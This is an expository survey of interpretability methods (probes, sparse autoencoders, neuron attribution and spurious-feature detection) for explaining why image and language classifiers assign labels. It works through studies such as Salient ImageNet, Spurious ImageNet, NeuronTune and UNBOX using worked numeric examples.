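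To find a concept direction, someone has to think of the concept first and label examples of it, so concept directions are good for checking a suspected reason but can't reveal one that nobody suspects. Matrix factorisation and class-wise principal components find directions without labelled concepts. But principal components can't provide more directions than the layer has neurons, so here they would give at most two directions for three features.

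A low score from a linear probe also doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Suppose a single neuron outputs feature 1 minus feature 2, and each feature is either 0 or 1. If the features are independent and equally common, the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each. A probe with a ReLU gets both right unless they occur together, which almost never happens if they are rare.

A high score also doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with chess transcripts in which probes on an untrained network predicted castling rights with a score of 0.89 out of 1. Castling rights are correlated with the move number, so the probes could predict them without any representation of the board.

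A direction can be as simple as a single neuron. In another experiment from the survey, researchers limited probes to a few neurons and found single neurons that detected French text. Ablating such a neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can evidently detect a concept well without having much effect on the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

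A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. It turns a layer's activations h into the strengths z of many features, usually far more than the layer has neurons, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

z = ReLU(U × h + b)

rebuilt h = D × z + c

Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise a loss with two parts:

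loss = squared distance between h and rebuilt h + λ × sum of the strengths

The first part rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards using few features at low strength. An autoencoder with three features could learn the fin, bowl and plant directions and represent a bowl photo with strengths of 0, 1 and 0. A researcher could then score and select these features instead of neurons.

The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, partly because the penalty shrinks feature strengths. If the correct strength is 1 and the autoencoder uses s, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength is 0.9, which is 10% too low even though the feature's direction is correct. Some newer designs remove this bias by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

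Autoencoders also leave some variance unexplained. For one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fitted curve in which the unexplained share levels off at about 19%, however many features the autoencoder has, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes anyone measured. When researchers removed the unexplained part from a small language model and left only the features the autoencoders had recovered, the model did much worse on a grammar task.

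However, a direction can vary a lot and still have little effect on the output. In another study, one autoencoder used 593 features on a cluster around a single such direction, which hardly affected the output beyond the first word. A version trained to preserve the network's output as well as its later activations used two features.

### Features that split or fall silent

An autoencoder can divide one feature into many even if the network makes no such division. Shi and colleagues report a demonstration using points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, data with exactly two true features. A randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best two-feature autoencoder across a wide range of penalties.

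The number of features is therefore a poor guide to the number of latent reasons. If an autoencoder split "fin" into ten features that were active on different photos, each feature might score too low to be selected, as with duplicated neurons. Grouping photos by their strongest feature would also count one reason as ten.

The penalty can also make a general feature stop activating wherever a more specific one is active, an effect called absorption. Suppose a network represents "fish" and "goldfish" as perpendicular directions, and every goldfish is a fish. There are two ways to reconstruct the activations perfectly.

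| Method | Strengths for a tench | Strengths for a goldfish | Sum for a goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | fish 1, goldfish 0 | fish 1, goldfish 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | fish 1, goldfish 0 | fish 0, goldfish 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the direction for "goldfish" is the sum of the two original directions, so it also supplies the fish part. Autoencoders usually keep every direction at length 1, which would raise the strength from 1 to about 1.41, still less than 2. The penalty is therefore lower for the second method, although the example doesn't show that training always produces it.

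If the label were "pet", a researcher who looked only at the "fish" feature might conclude that this feature played no part in labeling the goldfish photos. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Ablating the "short" feature lowered the logit of the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. A design that requires smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the activations on their own reduced the absorption rate on such spelling tasks from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

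The directions may not need much training, which is a more worrying result for automatic naming. Researchers kept some directions fixed at random values, or close to them, and trained the rest of the autoencoder. Descriptions of its features then predicted activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. But random directions worked much less well for controlling a network's answers by editing a few features. Being able to control the output is better evidence for a feature than a good description is.

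### The tower shared by churches and petrol pumps

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used features in this way to study a ResNet-18 image classifier with ten labels. The autoencoder rebuilt the 512 activations of the network's penultimate layer, and its feature strengths could be negative, unlike those in the formula above. For each label, Flovik averaged every feature's strength over the photos with that label and looked for the largest averages, ignoring the sign.

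Most labels had one dominant feature. A feature that is active on nearly all churches and nothing else mostly repeats the label "church", so it explains little. The weaker features were more informative. On a photo of a golf ball, one highlighted the ball's surface and two others highlighted parts of the golf club. If the label depends on the club, the club would be a spurious feature in Singla and Feizi's sense.

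To test a feature, Flovik changed the weights from the penultimate layer to the labels:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α × |c|)

Here c is the neuron's entry in the feature's direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus enhances the feature. Suppressing the dominant feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero with little effect on the other labels. But two other methods did about as well, and one of them, ROME, uses a single example and no autoencoder. Being able to disable a label therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right units.

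Another feature was active on church towers and on tower-like petrol pumps. Enhancing it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered that accuracy but left accuracy on churches largely unchanged. Flovik suggests that the network depends on the tower shape to recognise some older, column-shaped pumps, whereas it can also recognise churches by their steeples and stained glass. If so, "petrol pump" has a latent reason that applies to only some of its photos. One could test this by checking whether the photos that lost the label when the feature was suppressed were the ones with column-shaped pumps.

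Unexpectedly, suppressing the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and enhancing the feature slightly lowered it. Flovik concludes that the network has learned a spurious negative correlation, so that a tower counts as evidence against a chain saw.

A simpler explanation also fits. The network may have mistaken some chain saws for petrol pumps, in which case lowering the "petrol pump" logit would correct those mistakes even if the "chain saw" logit stayed the same.

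The edit also changes the weights of whole neurons, including neurons that other features share. In the two-neuron layer, suppressing the bowl with α = 1 would halve every weight from neuron 1. A photo with only a fin would lose half its logit, even though it contains no bowl. Comparing the chain-saw logits before and after the edit, on photos with and without towers, would help distinguish these explanations.

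Flovik also measures how much a label relies on a feature by finding the smallest α that reduces the label's logit, excluding the constant b, to zero. Suppose two neurons contribute 4 and 2, and their values of |c| are 0.5 and 0.1. A linear estimate gives 6 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 2), or about 2.7. But the first neuron's weight reaches zero at α = 2 and can't fall further, and the second's reaches zero only at α = 10, so the real threshold is 10. The estimate is a lower bound here, as Flovik also found in practice. The label usually changes before α reaches the real threshold, once another label's logit is higher.

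### A fairer comparison with neurons

Earlier results seemed to show that autoencoder features are better units than neurons. Shi and colleagues report that roughly 100 autoencoder features explained most of a small language model's behaviour on grammar tasks, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong neurons and an unsuitable way to select them.

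Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes one word position at a time. Each neuron in the MLP applies a nonlinear function to its own input. A matrix called the down-projection then mixes the resulting activations into a shorter list of numbers, which is the MLP's output. Earlier work counted the numbers in this output as neurons.

Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and its weights in the down-projection are 0.5, −1 and 0.3. The outputs are then 1, −2 and 0.6, and preserving that neuron's effect requires keeping all three. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection instead of its outputs, they needed selections about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than selections of autoencoder features.

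Arora and colleagues' second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP as the attribution method. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep networks and took ten backward passes, while RelP needs only one. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers when calculating the gradient for a particular sentence.

Gradient times input and RelP can give different scores for the activation function in Llama's MLPs, which multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1.28, the factor is about 0.22 and the output is −0.28. The function is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and gradient times input gives a score of zero. RelP holds the factor fixed at 0.22 and gets −1.28 × 0.22, which is the correct −0.28.

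RelP also halves the gradient where the network multiplies two activations together. If the activations are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient gives 12 for each, a total of 24, although their product is only 12. Halving the gradients gives 6 for each, which adds up to 12. RelP then scores each neuron by multiplying this modified gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on two contrasting sentences. The modified network is used only to select neurons, and the ablations are run on the original.

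Arora and colleagues compared the units on their grammar task, which has four kinds of sentence.

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Word that determines it |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | parents |
| The athlete that the managers | like | managers |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | athlete |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | secretaries |

The contrasting sentence changes that word from singular to plural or the reverse. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed. The comparison favored the autoencoders in one respect, because a selection of features could also include the autoencoder's error as an extra unit. But all the features came from one existing collection, and better autoencoders might do better.

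### How readable the neurons are

A small selection of neurons can still be hard to interpret. Even the best method for tracing how the neurons affect each other kept about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete selection still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas gives some idea of what the neurons mean. Earlier researchers had studied the same question in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and are trained to approximate a network's MLPs. The six groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the categories from that work, so researchers can find the same steps without training a second network.

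Individual neurons don't always match the names of their groups. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". These neurons may still help produce the right answer, but nobody would guess why from either description alone.

The single neuron that could switch most answers from the capital to the state belongs to the "say a capital" group. Its effect suggests that the model goes from state to capital in a separate step, but it isn't evidence that most steps depend so much on one neuron.

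These results make neurons a reasonable first choice. Using neurons requires no second network and introduces no reconstruction error, and a researcher can look for directions instead if the selected neurons are impossible to name.

### From templates to natural data

The grammar sentences are well suited to comparing units because they come from templates, so the researchers know which word determines the verb and can change only that word. If an explanation needed far more neurons than features even on these sentences, neurons would probably be a poor choice elsewhere.

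But the task also makes a short list of neurons easier to find. Because the researchers replace unselected activations with their means, a neuron that responds the same way to every sentence in a template keeps its usual activation. The 200 neurons therefore only have to carry the difference between singular and plural, not everything else the model needs to produce a verb. Film reviews with the same label don't share a template, so their mean activations would preserve much less.

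Templates also put the important word in the same place every time, which matters because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each word position. In ordinary text, the word that leads to a label can be anywhere, so a list of neurons at fixed positions would be of little use unless one first combined the positions.

Arora and colleagues also selected neurons without the contrasting sentences, using an activation of zero for comparison, which is a step towards natural data. Selections of neurons before the down-projection could again be considerably smaller than selections of the alternatives. However, the sentences still came from the same templates, and the score still compared the singular and plural verbs. The experiment shows that the method can work without pairs, but not whether it can find several unknown reasons for one label.

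Autoencoder features have not done well on natural datasets either. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of classifiers built on such features with ordinary logistic regression. The researchers made the task harder in four ways, including scarce data and wrong labels. The features did worse on average in all four, although they did better on some datasets. The comparison used concepts that people had named in advance, so it didn't measure how well the features reveal concepts that nobody has thought of, which they would need to do in the search for latent reasons.

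### Directions that the network doesn't use

A direction in a layer's activations can separate two kinds of input perfectly even if the later layers ignore it. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, therefore propose to look for directions in the network's gradients. Take the part of the network after some layer, with outputs g₁, g₂ and so on. For each input, one adds up the gradients of all these outputs:

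centroid entry for neuron j = ∂g₁/∂zⱼ + ∂g₂/∂zⱼ + …

The list of entries is the input's centroid. It resembles Leino and colleagues' influence measure for a single input when the quantity of interest is the sum of the outputs.

Suppose one neuron encodes the shape of a shirt and another its colour, and the later layers compute ReLU(shape) + 0 × colour. The activations separate red shirts from blue ones. But if the shape activation is positive, the centroid is (1, 0) for both colours, so grouping by centroids would put red and blue shirts in the same group.

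Walker and colleagues tested this idea on photos of clothes in ten colours. They varied how closely the colours matched the labels and trained probes to read the colour from the activations or the centroids. They report that probes on the centroids were less likely to detect colours that the network didn't use. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the centroids of image networks and obtained sparser features that were more useful for other tasks.

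They call a feature spurious if the network represents it without using it, but in Singla and Feizi's sense, a spurious feature may have a large effect on the label. If a network relies on the bowl to recognise goldfish, the centroids should still show the bowl.

Adding up the outputs can also hide a feature. If one label's logit equals a neuron's activation and another label's logit equals minus that activation, the two gradients cancel and the neuron's centroid entry is zero, even though the neuron decides between the labels. The problem is more basic at the penultimate layer, where the gradients are just the weights, so every photo has the same centroid. Centroids therefore can't separate two reasons for a label at that layer, which is where Singla and Feizi, Fel and colleagues, and Flovik looked for such reasons.

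## Which reasons found in image classifiers are spurious?

A network might label a photo "drake" because of the duck's head or because of the water around it, and selecting neurons can reveal both reasons. Someone then has to judge which reason is spurious and run an experiment to measure how much the label depends on it. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 labels and 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer, there are about two million neuron-label pairs to inspect.

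### Starting from mistakes

Barlow, a method that Singla and other researchers published in 2021, narrows the search by looking at the network's mistakes. It selects the neurons whose activations carry the most information about whether the network labelled a photo correctly. It then builds a decision tree, which sorts photos by questions about those activations, and looks for branches with many mistakes.

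Singla and Feizi point out that this approach misses a spurious reason that leads to correct labels. Suppose a network recognises drakes only by the water, and 90 of 100 drake photos show water. The network gets those 90 right and the other 10 wrong, so the water neuron carries all the information about the mistakes (about 0.47 bits). If all 100 photos show water, the network makes no mistakes, so no neuron can carry information about them. The network depends on water equally in both cases, but in the second, neither its accuracy nor Barlow reveals that dependence.

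Wong, Santurkar and Madry took a different route in 2021. They made the final layer sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero, so that each label depends on only a few neurons and a person can look at them all. According to Singla and Feizi, this can't explain the failures of ordinary networks, which are more accurate and more widely used than adversarially trained ones (networks trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs). They also object that crowd workers had to guess what several photos had in common without a heat map to guide them. (Singla and Feizi were arguing for their own method here, although Singla had also worked on Barlow.)

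### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi selected neurons from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by their contribution to the label, whether or not the label was correct. They chose 232 labels, mostly ones with very high or very low accuracy, and took five neurons for each, which gave 1,160 label-neuron pairs.

Five crowd workers judged each pair of neuron and label. One panel showed the five photos that activated the neuron most, out of all those the network had given that label. It also showed their heat maps and copies of the photos altered to increase the activation. A second panel described the label with a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photos. The workers had to say where the highlighted feature belonged and explain their answer. If most of them placed it outside the main object, the neuron counted as spurious for that label.

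By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 neurons were spurious, and 93 of the 232 labels had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three, so looking beyond the top five would probably reveal more. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the study to all 1,000 labels and found that 630 of 5,000 neurons were spurious, or about 13%, compared with 14% in the original study.

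The workers seem to have relied mainly on the heat maps. In their explanations, they wrote "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified", the study's word for the altered photos, only 29 times. This is a weakness, because the study included the altered photos for cases like the cougar behind wires.

A judgement based on five photos is useful only if the neuron responds to the same feature in other photos. For each of the 160 spurious neurons, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photos of the label that activated it most, about 5% of the label's total. Workers compared the heat maps of the top five and the bottom five of these 65. For 152 neurons, or 95%, most workers said that both sets highlighted the same feature. This supports applying the judgement to all 65 photos, but not to the label's other photos, where the neuron is less active and may respond to something else.

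### From one network to another

All of these neurons belong to the adversarially trained network, but Singla and Feizi wanted to draw conclusions about ordinary networks, which have different neurons and may rely on different features.

Their noise test avoids having to match neurons between networks. The neuron's heat map becomes a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which controls where the noise goes:

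noisy photo = photo + σ × random noise × mask

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. The researcher runs an ordinary network on the noisy photos and measures how far its accuracy falls. The adversarially trained network only locates the region, so any drop in accuracy reflects how the ordinary network behaves. Singla and Feizi added noise instead of blacking out the region because ordinary networks have not seen black patches in training, and the unfamiliar patches alone could reduce their accuracy.

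In this test, noise on the spurious features of drakes lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 far more than noise on the core features. But the masks for spurious features often cover more of the picture, so the total noise is greater. Singla and Feizi therefore also raised σ for the core features until the total noise was similar. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their examples.

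| Label | Core feature, σ = 0.25 | Core feature, similar total noise | Spurious feature, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 |
| ringlet (a butterfly) | 0 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| coucal (a bird) | 0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| house finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |

The result for drakes still holds, but the order reverses for the coucal and the house finch. Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar after this correction, but they are not similar for these two birds. They also report that for 34 of the 93 labels, some spurious feature caused a drop at least 20 points larger than some core feature did. That count uses the same σ for both, so it is probably too high. Averaged over labels, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

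The noise test therefore only partly answers the objection. It shows directly that an ordinary network is sensitive to a region, but the water is still clearly visible at σ = 0.25, so the test doesn't show what would happen without the water. It also can't reveal a cue that the ordinary network uses but the adversarially trained one doesn't, because no neuron would supply a mask for that cue.

### Components that vary within a label

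Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, look for directions instead of single neurons. They list every neuron's contribution to the label for each training photo with that label, and subtract the average list. Principal component analysis then finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which the lists vary most. Each component adds a certain amount to a photo's logit:

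α₁ = (sum of the entries of v₁) × (the photo's position along v₁, measured from the average)

logit = average logit + α₁ + α₂ + …

In the earlier example where the "goldfish" logit is A + 0.5B, the contributions are (3, 0.5) for a shoal and (3, 0) for a single fish. If the two kinds of photo are equally common, the average is (3, 0.25). The contributions vary only along (0, 1), so α is +0.25 for a shoal and −0.25 for a single fish. Neuron A does not affect α because it contributes the same amount to every photo.

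Components therefore work well for finding a cue that appears in only some of a label's photos, but a spurious feature that contributed equally to all of them would drop out, as A does.

The method can also fail to distinguish two reasons that lead to the same logit. In the first goldfish example, the large outline contributed 3 for the single fish and 0 for the shoal, and the small bodies did the reverse. Along the direction that separates these photos, one contribution rises as much as the other falls, so the entries of v add up to zero. This makes α zero for both photos even though their reasons differ.

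Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase α. They kept the ten components whose images received the highest probability for the label. A person then marked a component as spurious if three conditions held:

- The generated image mainly showed something other than the labelled object.
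- The five training photos with the highest α consistently showed the same thing.
- The heat maps were mostly off the object.

One researcher reviewed all 1,000 labels in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained across 233 labels. One component for "hummingbird" was a bird feeder, visible in about 15% of the training photos.

### Photos of a cue without the object

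Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the label when the object is absent. They don't object to every spurious feature, because people also use context to recognise things.

Spurious ImageNet is a test set of real photos for checking this. For each of 100 labels, it has 75 photos that show the cue but not the object, such as graffiti without a freight car or plants without a koala. Some of the examined photos of hummingbird feeders had bees on the feeder. The networks still labeled these photos "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet label.

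A network's score on the test set is the probability that it ranks a real photo of the object above a photo of the cue alone. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A vision transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet photos scored 0.850. The same design scored 0.917 when, before training on the standard photos, it was trained on a larger collection that has separate labels for some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags.

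The components came from a single network, but the photos found with them also misled networks with quite different designs. This is a better answer to the objection about using one network's neurons to judge another. However, the researchers accepted a photo only if at least two of four classifiers had mislabeled it, so the test set shows that such mistakes happen but not how often they happen on ordinary photos of bird feeders.

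The earlier neuron-based method had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 labels, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". This is probably not just because the original study covered only 232 labels. The totals Neuhaus and colleagues give for that method, 630 features over 357 labels, match those from the extension to all 1,000 labels.

We can't tell from the number 46 which method is better, because Neuhaus and colleagues built the test set from their own findings, so it contains nothing that their method missed. They acknowledge that this may bias the test set. The earlier method also found nearly twice as many features overall, though with looser criteria.

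Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two methods more fairly by applying both to Singla and Feizi's network and examining the top five results from each. For "hummingbird", the top five neurons responded to similar photos and did not detect the feeder, while the top five components responded to more varied groups of photos.

### Subtracting the spurious part

Once someone has marked a component as spurious, a correction called SpuFix removes its positive contribution from the logit:

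new logit = logit − sum over spurious components of max(α, 0)

This correction requires no retraining or new labels. If neuron B were spurious in the goldfish example, the shoal's logit would fall from 3.5 to 3.25 rather than to 3, because α is only the part of B's contribution above its average. If only 15% of the photos showed shoals, B's average contribution would be 0.075, α would be 0.425, and the new logit would be 3.075. The correction therefore removes a larger share of a rare cue's contribution than of a common one's.

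To correct a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for a direction along which that network's contributions rise and fall with α across the label's training photos. They then remove the positive part of the contributions along that direction.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious ImageNet score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, source of the components | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
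| Singla and Feizi's adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 57.2% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| Vision transformer, first trained on more data | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The correction transfers well between the two adversarially trained networks. The three ordinary networks gain much less. They had less room to improve, but even VOLO-D5, which gains the most of them, closes only about a fifth of its gap to a perfect score. Evidently, a cue can mislead many networks without having an equally clear direction in each.

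### Ranking photos by spuriosity

Wang and colleagues use the spurious neurons to sort photos that people already have. A photo's spuriosity is the average, over the label's spurious neurons, of:

(activation − mean activation for the label) / standard deviation for the label

Suppose "otter" has two spurious neurons, and on one photo their activations are 2 and 0 standard deviations above the mean. The photo's spuriosity is their average, 1. Photos of otters in rippling water rank high, and those of otters on land rank low.

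They compared the accuracy of 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photos of each label. Every network did worse on the low-ranked photos, and for most networks the gap averaged 10 to 30 percentage points across labels. Labels with large gaps in one network also tended to have large gaps in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. This suggests that the cues matter to other networks too, not only to the one that supplied the neurons.

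The test uses real, unedited photos, which avoids the problems with noise. But an otter on land may also be further away or half hidden by grass, so the missing water may not explain the whole gap.

For 15.7% of the labels with a spurious feature, the gap was negative, meaning accuracy was lower when the cue was present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower on photos with high spuriosity. Its spurious feature is the body of the car, which is a core feature for several other labels. Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other label.

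Problems with the labels cause some of these mistakes. For the five labels with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked photos contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

The ranking can also help repair a network. Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five networks, using the 100 lowest-ranked training photos for each of 357 labels. The gaps shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Training on randomly chosen photos did not close the gaps.

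### NeuronTune and the return to mistakes

All of these methods need a person to look at neurons or components. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, remove that step by going back to the network's mistakes. For each neuron and each label, they compute:

spuriousness score = median activation on misclassified photos − median activation on correctly labelled photos

Both medians include only photos that truly belong to the label, and a neuron with a positive score counts as biased. For example, suppose a network that sorts waterbirds from landbirds relies too much on the background. These invented medians are for a neuron that responds to water.

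| True label | Correctly labelled photos | Misclassified photos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| landbird | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Most of the misclassified waterbirds are on land, and most of the misclassified landbirds are on water. The neuron's score is positive for landbirds, and one positive score is enough to count a neuron as biased. NeuronTune sets all the biased neurons to zero and retrains the final layer with equal numbers of photos per label. It then repeats both steps.

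Theorems about a much simpler model, with two linear layers, support the method. Each input has a core part and a spurious part. The label is a weighted sum of the core part plus noise. The spurious part agrees with the label on most inputs and has the opposite sign on the rest. It is much less noisy than the core part, so it is easier to learn from. In this model, a positive score identifies neurons that push towards the wrong label on inputs where the spurious part and the label have opposite signs.

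According to a further theorem, suppressing these neurons and retraining brings the model closer to an unbiased one. The theorem assumes that every neuron is about equally aligned with the core and spurious parts, which excludes neurons that respond to the background alone, such as the water neuron in the table. The improvement comes entirely from a better weight on the core part, while the weight on the spurious part stays the same.

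The rule for combining labels also assumes that a neuron biased for one label can't be core for another, which Zheng and colleagues argue is true in a well-defined task. This may be reasonable with two kinds of bird. But Wang and colleagues found that most spurious features in ImageNet were core for some other label, so the rule could remove many useful neurons there. Even with two labels, a core neuron could get a positive score if most of the misclassified landbirds looked like waterbirds.

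Researchers usually measure success on such datasets by worst-group accuracy. They group the photos by label and spurious feature, for example into waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and report the lowest accuracy among the groups. The table compares ordinary training, retraining the final layer with balanced labels but without suppressing any neurons, and NeuronTune.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Retraining without suppression | NeuronTune |
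|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments (text) | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

Suppressing neurons made a large difference on CelebA and a moderate one on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On CivilComments, nearly all of the gain came from retraining with balanced labels. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points on each of the four datasets, for instance from 97.3% to 94.4% on Waterbirds.

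Weakening the biased neurons did not improve worst-group accuracy. In a version of the CelebA experiment that also used half of the validation photos for retraining, setting the neurons to zero gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. Multiplying their activations by 0.2 gave 71.5%, slightly worse than leaving them alone. This makes sense because retraining can make up for a smaller activation with a larger weight.

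Much like Barlow, NeuronTune can't find biased neurons for a label on which the network makes no mistakes, because there are no misclassified photos to take a median over. Using training photos to find the biased neurons reduced worst-group accuracy from 92.2% to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network had already memorised patterns in those photos. The method therefore needs new photos in which the spurious correlation sometimes fails.

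### Searching without access to neurons

Companies often offer a classifier only through an interface that returns probabilities, so outsiders cannot see its neurons. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues under that restriction.

1. An image generator draws a picture from a short description.
2. The classifier returns its probability for the label under study.
3. The program compares the probability with a running average of earlier ones and with a target value.
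4. One language model uses the result to suggest changes to the description, and another rewrites it.

UNBOX also takes single words from the best descriptions, draws a picture for each, and keeps the five words with the highest probabilities. This resembles Neuhaus and colleagues' test of whether a cue is enough without the object. A search takes up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours per label.

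Carnemolla and colleagues compared the resulting words with the labels' real names. On a ResNet-50, UNBOX had a similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.77 for CLIP-Dissect, which uses the neurons. On a vision transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49 and CLIP-Dissect 0.27. Lacking access to neurons is evidently not always a disadvantage. But this comparison doesn't test how well either method finds spurious reasons, because a method that returned "goldfish" for the label "goldfish" would score very well.

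The Waterbirds experiment is more relevant. The search started from "a picture of a bird" and used another model to describe the pictures that received a high probability. It found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used such words to sort the training photos into groups, then trained a new classifier to do well on the worst group. UNBOX's worst-group accuracy was 88.6% on Waterbirds, which is lower than NeuronTune's, and 90.0% on CelebA, which is higher. The results aren't directly comparable, because NeuronTune retrains only the final layer. The repair with UNBOX also needs the training photos, although the search doesn't.

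Like the classifier, the image generator has learned to associate some objects with others. A prompt for a branch may well produce an image with a bird sitting on it, and the bird could then raise the probability. UNBOX also can't measure how many real photos get their label because of a cue, since it doesn't use real photos. Neurons can be used to rank existing photos by how strongly the cue is present.

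### Who decides

Singla and Feizi first told their crowd workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change what the object was. Workers marked "limbs" as spurious for "dog", because a dog without legs is still recognisably a dog. The researchers then changed the definition so that any part of the object counted as core. The count of 160 spurious neurons therefore depends on how the question was worded as well as on the network.

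Whether a neuron is spurious also depends on the label, so a list of spurious neurons is of little use without the labels they are spurious for. Wang and colleagues show a neuron that responds to flowers and is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

The methods also count features by different criteria. Singla and Feizi's workers call the water behind a drake spurious because it isn't part of the duck. Neuhaus and colleagues would call it harmful only if the network labelled an empty pond "drake". NeuronTune would flag the water neuron only if it was more active on mistakes than on correct labels. A network could fail any one of these tests and pass the other two, so comparing the methods' totals makes little sense.

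NeuronTune still relies on people to choose the labels and the photos that reveal the mistakes. If every validation photo of a drake showed water, the score would have no basis for flagging water as spurious. Judging whether a reason is spurious can also require expertise. Crowd workers can tell a duck from a pond, but they would be much less help with the groups of chest X-rays that NeuCEPT found.

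### Cues that have no location

Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may not find cues such as gender or race, which have no region of their own for a heat map to highlight. Image-wide properties such as blur, which Dreyer and colleagues' prototypes exposed, are hard to find for the same reason. A noise mask doesn't help, because noise on a face affects everything about the face at once.

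Comparing photos can reveal some of these cues. Wang and colleagues trained a new final layer on an adversarially trained network to tell blond from brown hair in CelebA. Some of the neurons that contributed most to the labels had heat maps that covered the face instead of the hair. This suggested that the face affected the label, but didn't show which of its features did. The photos that activated these neurons most seemed to show people of one race, and those that activated them least seemed to show people of another. Wang and colleagues concluded that a network might associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin.

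This hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from looking at a few photos, and the two sets could also differ in lighting and colour balance. Measuring accuracy on blond people with brown skin, under similar lighting, would test the hypothesis directly.

NeuronTune doesn't need a cue to be in a particular place in the image. It made a large gain on CelebA, where the known spurious feature is gender. But the score doesn't show what the suppressed neurons responded to, so anyone looking for the reason would still have to compare the photos.

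## How are reasons found when a language model labels text?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron outputs an activation at every token. A film review of 300 tokens therefore gives 300 activations per neuron. Before ranking neurons for the label "positive", a researcher has to reduce each neuron's activations to one number or use the activation at one token.

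Choosing between the mean and the maximum can change how neurons rank. Suppose one neuron outputs 10 on an insult and 0 on the other 99 tokens of a comment, while another outputs 0.5 on every token. Their means are 0.1 and 0.5, but their maximums are 10 and 0.5. Ranking by the mean would put the second neuron first, although the insult is the more likely reason for the label "toxic".

The position of an activation can also be misleading, because language models pass information between tokens. A neuron may be active on a full stop because of a word earlier in the sentence. Many classifiers rely on this and compute the label from the activations at one special token, which reflect the whole text.

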